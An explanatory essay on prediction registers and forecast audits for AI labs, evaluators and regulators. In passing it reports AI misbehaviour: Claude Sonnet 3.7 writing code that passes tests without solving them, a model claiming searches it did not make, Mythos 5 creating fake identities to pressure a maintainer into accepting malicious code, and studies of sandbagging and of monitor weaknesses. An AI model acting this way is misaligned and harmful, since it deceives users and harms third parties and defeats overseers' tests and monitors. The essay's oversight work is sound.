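Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found vulnerabilities in the system as it existed up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes. A test like this shows whether a safeguard fails, but it could have checked OpenAI's judgment of the safeguard only if the company had stated beforehand how likely the safeguard was to fail.

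### Bad behavior before and after release

In its February report, Anthropic also compared how earlier models behaved after release with how they had behaved in tests, and found no major, safety-relevant difference. The less serious problems that appeared in use, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 writing code that passed a programming test without solving the problem, had "generally" appeared in tests before release.

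This is useful evidence, because a company that misses a problem in testing can't prepare for it. But Anthropic did not say how many problems it compared or how often each one occurred before and after release. "Generally" could mean 19 problems out of 20 or 12 out of 20. The comparison would also count a problem as found in testing even if the model misbehaved once in 10,000 conversations during tests and once in 500 in real use.

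Anthropic also said it would expect to hear about a significant fraction of serious incidents from affected users, even in places it did not monitor. A letter to the company published by Rep. Casar's office describes incidents that took much longer to be discovered. By Anthropic's account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing old test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In one incident, Mythos 5 correctly reasoned that publishing a software package would be an attack if its environment were real, then wrongly concluded that it was in a simulation.

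These incidents happened during testing, so they don't directly contradict Anthropic's expectation about users, but they show that a company can hold evidence of an error for months without reading it. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He is a critic, but the dates come from Anthropic, and they suggest that OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

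In August Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment, the risk that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend, from "very low but not negligible" to "low". It still considered unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely". For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic also included a review by Claude, even though part of the question was whether models like Claude could be trusted.

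Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions. But the public may never hear of a review that a company vetoes, so published reviews can't show how often a company accepts criticism. METR expected later reviews to follow different terms, which Anthropic had already announced. For the November assessment, METR at least had the right to disclose redactions.

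### Do evaluators check themselves?

Independent evaluators also make forecasts, and some of these were wrong about the acceleration. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected to find much of it. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in one document released with Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in another.

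These misses do not discredit METR's November estimate, because people who expected little acceleration and then found a lot are harder to suspect of seeing what they wanted to see. But METR could learn more from the misses if its staff had recorded their probabilities before seeing the data. It could then compare each person's first estimate with the team's final one, and later with whatever outsiders learn about the true pace.

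METR has reviewed at least five of Anthropic's risk arguments since October 2025. Its agreement that a risk was "very low" is as hard to test as Anthropic's own rating. METR's narrower claims will be the best test of its judgment. If Anthropic releases the redacted evidence, others can check whether that evidence supported a factor of 2 and whether AI caused most of the increase.

### Who has a duty to look back?

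Anthropic's reviews of its past work are mostly voluntary. In its February report, Anthropic promised that future reports would review its decisions about developing and releasing models and admit any missed goals on its safety roadmap. The promise did not cover the accuracy of earlier risk ratings. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees that helps choose Anthropic's board, can request an external review. According to Mowshowitz, the Trust had not requested one for the August report when Anthropic published it.

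The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts. Companies can sign its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the code, developers of the most powerful models should estimate when they will build one that exceeds the highest risk level their existing models have reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions.

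At least once a year, signatories must also reassess their safety frameworks and check whether they have followed them. The code does not require them to compare last year's estimate with what happened. The European Commission's AI Office receives the frameworks and could make the comparison. If a company predicted in 2025 that it would reach a new risk level in 2028 and reached it in 2026, the office would have the predicted and actual dates.

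California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment when they release a new model. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Anthropic handles the law's requirements in separate documents, partly because the law has its own definition of catastrophic risk.

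SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but excuses those a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, even if they were badly mistaken. That is fair to forecasters, but nobody has to count the honest mistakes. The incident reports will not provide that count because, like post-mortems, they cover only failures.

Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models for the government, has no statutory duty to review its past judgments, but it does investigate its own accidents. During one of its tests in July 2026, the AI model Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack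 less often. This was a careful study of one failure, and it gives little evidence of how often the institute's other assessments are right.

The International AI Safety Report, written by an international group of experts with the backing of about 30 governments, summarizes the current evidence on what AI can do and what risks it poses. New editions update that evidence, but the authors' mandate does not require them to grade the previous edition. They could easily add a few pages listing its main judgments and noting which ones the past year's evidence has confirmed, contradicted or left open.

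The US Congress can demand evidence that evaluators are not allowed to publish. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full assessment and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic. This could establish whether the August report was misleading, but an inquiry into one disputed sentence would not check the company's other judgments.

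## How could an AI institution run a standing audit of its own predictions?

An AI institution could log its important predictions with probabilities and deadlines, have someone other than the forecaster check them, and decide in advance what it will do differently if the predictions score badly. OpenAI has already tried much of this. In March 2026 it registered predictions of how often its GPT-5.4 Thinking model would misbehave after release, and later published how far off they were. The trial covered common faults in ordinary chats, which are much easier to count than catastrophes.

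### OpenAI's trial

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI team took users' real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model graded these replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing banned sexual content or lying about tool use. The team used the share of bad replies as its prediction of the rate after release. To measure the actual rate, it graded a sample of real replies from the second and third weeks after release in the same way.

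The team filed its predictions on a public registry on March 6, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new predictions on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The benchmark was a forecast that each kind of misbehavior would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. OpenAI's predictions were more accurate than the benchmark in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. Williams and colleagues also found that they had copied one of the previous model's rates as 74 cases per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7. Correcting this turned a small average lead over the benchmark into a small deficit, though chance could explain either. They reported the results from both before and after the correction.

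The predictions beat the benchmark in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging because a company most needs to foresee changes, but nobody knew in advance which categories would change. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The team predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the true figure was 35.2. The team attributes this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, without which its largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

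An auditor would still object that OpenAI wrote the predictions, supplied the model that graded the replies and judged the results. An auditor would also object that the three hypotheses OpenAI registered, about how well the method predicts and whether new kinds of misbehavior would appear, do not commit it to doing anything if the predictions fail.

### What to log

The institution should log every uncertain claim that supports a decision, such as a release or a piece of advice to a minister. If forecasters can choose which claims to log, they will tend to choose the ones they are sure of.

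Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice already write down many claims that an audit could check. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they must tell the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that argument would fail. They could give each condition a probability and enter it in the audit. They must also apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and the code lists the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example of what the margin should reflect. To account for that accuracy properly, a company needs a record of past assessments and how they turned out.

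An entry might look like this:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The bioweapon filter will hold against outside testers for 30 days after release |
| Probability | 80% |
| Logged / deadline | January 15 / April 30 |
| Resolution rule | The filter fails if testers get a full answer to any of 50 agreed questions; if nobody tests it, the entry counts as "not tested" |
| Who resolves it | An outside reviewer who has not seen the probability |
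| Simple forecast | 60%, because three of the last five filters held |
| Reasons | Internal testers failed to get past it in 400 hours |
| Decision it supports | Public release |
| Subject, priority, level of review | Safeguards, high, reviewed by two teams |

The reasons behind a forecast help an auditor learn which forecasting methods work. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts?*, a LessWrong post, gives two old forecasts of when AI would reach human-level generality. One forecaster reasoned from how long the field had gone without success and arrived at a median of 2072. Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned from the growth of computing power and arrived at 2034. With only the two dates, an auditor could tell which forecaster was closer but not which method deserved more trust next time.

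Recording each prediction's subject shows where forecasters are weak. The State of AI Report broke down its first 59 graded predictions by topic, counting partial hits as half. It scored 75 percent on what companies would do and 38 percent on both geopolitics and investment, though it made only four predictions on each of those two topics. Friedman and Zeckhauser also suggest recording how much review each estimate received, so that an agency can learn whether review improves accuracy. AI companies review their risk reports internally too, and the same record would show whether that helps.

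### Fixing the rules before the outcome

The forecaster should write the claim, but a colleague should set the deadline and the resolution rule and look for outcomes the rule doesn't cover. *Will a Western frontier AI lab confirm an instance of unprompted strategic sandbagging* (2026), from a set of forecasting questions about AI safety, shows how detailed such a rule can be. Sandbagging means a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. The question names the five companies and four outside testers whose confirmation counts, and it excludes cases where testers told the model to underperform. The answer is no if none of them has confirmed a case by December 31, 2027.

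That default is convenient for a forecasting contest but wrong for an audit. A company that never looks for sandbagging will never confirm any, so its reassuring forecast will score very well. An audit therefore needs "not tested" as a separate result and should publish the number of such entries next to the score.

Nobody should be able to change or delete an entry afterwards. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of AI agents that improve themselves, stored its predictions in dated files and printed a hash of each file in its computer logs. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The study lists every registered prediction with its outcome, including those that were wrong. One prediction was that a monitor would miss at most 10 percent of failures, but the monitor missed 21 out of 50.

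A company could rewrite its own logs, so it should publish a hash of each entry or send it to an outsider. This works for secret entries too, because a hash does not reveal the text. Someone could still guess a short entry and check whether the hash matches, so the company should add a long random string to each entry before hashing it. If an entry's rule proves faulty, the company should close the entry with an explanation and open a new one, leaving both on record.

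### Scoring twelve entries

Suppose a company logs twelve predictions and checks them all a year later.

| Invented entry | Stated probability | Happened? |
|---|---|---|
| The next model scores above 70% on a hacking test | 0.8 | Yes |
| The next model passes a test of entry-level research | 0.8 | Yes |
| The bioweapon filter holds for 30 days | 0.8 | No |
| A monitor catches 95% of planted attacks | 0.8 | No |
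| A freely downloadable model matches the hacking score within six months | 0.2 | Yes |
| One kind of misbehavior doubles after release | 0.2 | Yes |
| An outside evaluator rates a risk higher than the company did | 0.2 | No |
| The model outscores virologists on a laboratory test | 0.2 | No |
| Investigators confirm a theft of the model's parameters | 0.05 | No |
| An AI agent disables its own monitoring | 0.05 | No |
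| A government orders the model off the market | 0.05 | No |
| Prosecutors charge someone with using the model to make a toxin | 0.05 | No |

The squared gaps between forecast and outcome add up to 1.36 for the entries at 0.8, another 1.36 for those at 0.2, and 0.01 for those at 0.05. Dividing the total of 2.73 by twelve gives a Brier score of 0.2275. Four of the twelve events happened, so someone who had said 33 percent every time would have scored 0.2222. The company did slightly worse, despite its knowledge of its own products.

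The decomposition shows why:

0.2222 (outcome variance) − 0.0556 (discrimination) + 0.0608 (calibration error) = 0.2275

The company could partly distinguish likely events from unlikely ones, since none of the events it called very unlikely happened, while half of the others did. But it was overconfident about the rest. Half of the events it gave an 80 percent chance happened, and so did half of those it gave 20 percent. This overconfidence worsened its score slightly more than its ability to distinguish events improved it. If it had given all eight of these events a 50 percent chance and left the other four at 5 percent, it would have scored 0.1675.

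So the company should move its 80% and 20% forecasts toward 50% until it has evidence that it can tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones, rather than make every forecast more cautious. It should then look at the individual entries. Both forecasts of what the next model could do came true, and both forecasts that a safeguard would work failed. That suggests the company should question how it tests its safeguards and plan its next release assuming the filter may fail.

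Twelve entries can only suggest this. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gave four events an 80 percent chance each, two or fewer would happen 18 percent of the time. With 20 such events, ten or fewer would happen only about one time in 400. The discrimination might also be luck. If the four events that happened had been scattered at random among the twelve entries, none would have fallen in the 5 percent group about one time in seven. The four entries in that group are also weak evidence that 5 percent was right, since four events with a 20 percent chance each would all fail to happen 41 percent of the time.

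As a benchmark, the company could replace the year's own base rate, which nobody knew in advance, with the previous model's results, which OpenAI used, or with outsiders' forecasts on the same questions. Chan's *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (2024) suggests comparing developers with a group that knows only basic facts about a model, such as its size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that predicts no more accurately than this group is learning little from its tests.

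### Acting on a bad score

The company should write down what a bad score will trigger before it has one. For example, it could commit that if its last 20 or more resolved entries about safeguards score worse than the simple forecast, it will widen its safety margin, plan on the observed failure rate instead of its stated one, and have an outsider test the safeguards before the next release. The rule should apply to its methods and not to individual staff, who may have been unlucky.

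In a proposal published by the research organization GovAI, Chan imagines a system in which developers need a license to release risky models. A developer submits a model with its test results, and the regulator designs more tests. The developer's staff then predict whether the model will pass each one, working in a controlled room where they cannot run it. If they do little better than chance, the regulator can demand more testing or closer monitoring, or block the release until their predictions improve.

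The regulator would need to define chance carefully, because if a model fails nine out of ten tests, a developer who always answers "fail" will be right 90 percent of the time without understanding the model. Chan also points out that underestimating a dangerous ability is usually worse than overestimating it, but that if regulators penalize underestimates more, developers will exaggerate. To counter this, Chan suggests grading the reasoning as well as the answer and looking for developers who consistently overestimate. If developers gave their predictions as probabilities, the regulator could measure accuracy with an ordinary proper scoring rule and decide separately how much risk to accept.

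*Ban development of unpredictable powerful models?* suggests that, at regular points during training, developers might have to pass a test of how well they can predict their own model's outputs before continuing. This would catch problems before a dangerous model is finished. But a developer might predict the wording of a model's replies quite well and still not know what the model would do with new tools.

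The results should go to people who can act on them. One way to comply with the EU's code is to assign risk oversight to a board committee and risk monitoring to an executive who does not run research or products. That executive could keep the register, and the committee could check that the company follows its own rules. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust would be an obvious recipient of the results. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* updates, the Trust gained the power in April 2026 to approve the company's choice of external reviewers, and it must receive regular briefings.

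### Companies, evaluators and government institutes

All three kinds of institution could use the same register, but each would have to keep different things from the public.

| Institution | Publish | Delay | Withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Yearly totals, the share of entries not tested, and resolved entries about released models | Predictions about unreleased models, until release or for at most a year | Weapons questions, ways around safeguards, research methods |
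| Independent evaluator | Its own forecasts and scores, its terms of access, and how much each client removed | Newly found weaknesses, while the client fixes them | Clients' trade secrets and users' data |
| Government institute | Yearly totals by subject, on a fixed date | Forecasts about companies' unreleased models, and classified entries that are no longer sensitive | Intelligence sources and details of attacks |

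A company's lawyers will probably be the first to object to logging predictions. Suppose the company logs a 20 percent chance that a filter will fail, releases the model anyway, and someone is hurt. The entry would be evidence that the company knew of the risk. But California's law excuses mistaken statements about catastrophic risk that a company made in good faith and on reasonable grounds, and a dated entry that records the company's reasons could help prove both. That exception would not protect the company from a claim for the harm itself. Lawmakers could bar courts from using entries as proof of fault, but this would also shield a company that ignored its own warnings.

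Commercial secrets are easier to handle. A company can publish the hash of a secret entry immediately and the text a year later, when competitors have less use for it. Regulators do not have to wait, because signatories of the EU code must give the AI Office unredacted reports on each model, except where national security law requires redactions. Signatories may remove sensitive details only from the published summaries. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes sections on publication, redactions and external review for its risk reports, so a register could follow the same procedure.

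An evaluator depends on companies for the evidence it needs to check its own forecasts. When it published its simulation work, OpenAI acknowledged that the most informative evidence about how leading models behave is often available only to the companies that built them. An evaluator's contract should therefore guarantee it data from both before and after a model's release, and the right to publish its own scores. Under the EU code, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models on the market, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days.

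If an evaluator has only a few clients, publishing their combined results could reveal individual clients' figures. With two clients, each could subtract its own results from the total to work out the other's. The evaluator should instead get each client's consent, before it starts, to publish that client's figures separately. It should also log its forecasts before it sees any confidential data, so that comparing them with its later forecasts would show how much the access improved its judgment.

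Evaluators can also make some predictions without a company's help. Williams and colleagues repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 with recent private conversations. Using the public data, the team correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 64 percent of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. Such predictions are useful as a rough check on a company's claims, though the team tested them only on OpenAI's models in chat.

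Government institutes often learn about new AI abilities late. GovAI's *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* argued that the British government could not foresee advances in AI, and proposed a pilot in which companies would share information with officials. If companies also shared their prediction registers, officials could compare the forecasts and see which had been reliable. An institute with security-cleared staff could check whether the predictions that companies keep secret came true.

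Ministers may press an institute for reassuring numbers when they want investment, or for alarming ones when they want a new law. The institute needs a rule against changing probabilities after staff have logged them, and a publication date set by law, like that of Britain's economic forecaster. A cleared outside auditor could check a random sample of classified entries. Ministers could still pressure staff before they log a forecast, and this would come to light only if staff were willing to complain.

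### Where the intelligence model does not fit

An AI company can audit its predictions much faster than an intelligence agency can. The CIA's reviewers in 1972 waited five years to judge the estimates of 1967, while OpenAI had the data to check 20 predictions three weeks after release. Many AI predictions concern test scores, so there is no vague outcome to interpret. A company can also write new questions whenever it needs a larger sample, and it can run a better test on an old model it has kept, whereas an intelligence agency cannot run new tests on a country as it was years ago.

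A forecast about one AI model may resolve only after the company has replaced that model, whereas an estimate about the Soviet Union could still matter ten years later. The register should therefore measure the company's judgment across several models, and its entries should fall due within months where possible. Signatories of the EU code must normally update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, and each update would be a natural time to resolve old entries and log new ones.

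Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehavior rate varied more from week to week within one release than from one model to the next. Changes to the model's instructions and to what users ask may explain this. An entry therefore needs exact dates and a description of the product, or the company could choose a favorable week afterwards.

Intelligence analysts usually forecast what other people will do, while a company often forecasts its own actions. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had met two goals on its safety roadmap, including one to launch a set of ambitious research projects. The company deserves credit for keeping its promises, but this doesn't show that it forecasts well. A company can also make a forecast come true by changing a threshold, delaying a test or holding back a model. The register should list promises separately and score only outcomes that the company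 does not control. If a company decision affects an outcome, the entry should state that decision as a condition, such as "if we release the model with this filter".

The most important safety claims may go untested. For example, a company may say that its safeguards would stop a well-funded government, but such an attacker may never try to break them. The company can still log smaller predictions that it can test, such as how long a hired team of experts will need to break in. If it cannot find any test that bears on the claim, it should list the claim as untested rather than omit it.

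### Cost, false comfort and chilled warnings

In reply to critics who say that such a system would cost too much, Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that even a small improvement would justify a large outlay when the stakes are high, and that the work is modest if the people who make the estimates also log them. If an institution logged 200 predictions a year, and each took half an hour to write and 13 minutes to check, the work would take about 143 hours, or less than four weeks of one person's time. The 13 minutes is the time a human forecaster took to check each of Bosse and colleagues' questions. The tests require more resources, since OpenAI's study analyzed about 1.3 million conversations, but companies already run many tests.

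Chan raises a harder version of the objection, that developers could run more tests and skip the predictions. If the extra tests all suggest that a model is safe, it may not matter that some results were surprising. This argument holds only if the company can test everything that matters before it acts, which it never can, because users will try things that testers did not. The decision therefore rests on judgment about the untested cases, and only predictions show how good that judgment is. Chan also suspects that all developers may predict about equally badly, in which case scoring each one would add little, but a single round of tests would reveal that.

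A company with excellent scores on common faults might wrongly claim that it had earned trust about rare ones. OpenAI's method works for faults that occur a few times in every 100,000 replies, but Williams and colleagues point out that it would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have only about a one in ten chance of containing it.

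To prevent this, the institution should never combine the two kinds of claim in one score. It should widen its safety margins after a bad score, but it should not narrow the margins for catastrophes after a good score on common faults. This reduces companies' reward for forecasting well, but that reward would be for the wrong skill. Outsiders can help by asking how many of the claims behind a release were in the register and how many of those anyone had tested.

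People may also stop raising alarms if they know that someone will score them, though the Brier score gives them little reason to stop. A warning of 5 percent is penalized only 0.0025 if nothing happens, while a forecast of zero is penalized 1 if the disaster comes. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that a record would help officials who now have to guess how much their warnings staff exaggerate, and would give the staff less reason to exaggerate. They add that a record would protect good analysts who get one important judgment wrong.

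Those replies address the fear of embarrassment better than the fear of lawsuits. An employee may willingly log a 20 percent chance of serious harm, but the company's lawyers may ask for a lower number or a vaguer claim. The institution can reduce this pressure by letting staff log forecasts without a manager's approval and by keeping a separate channel for warnings that nobody can yet put a number on. An outside auditor should be able to read both the forecasts and the warnings, and interview staff privately about warnings that never reached the register.
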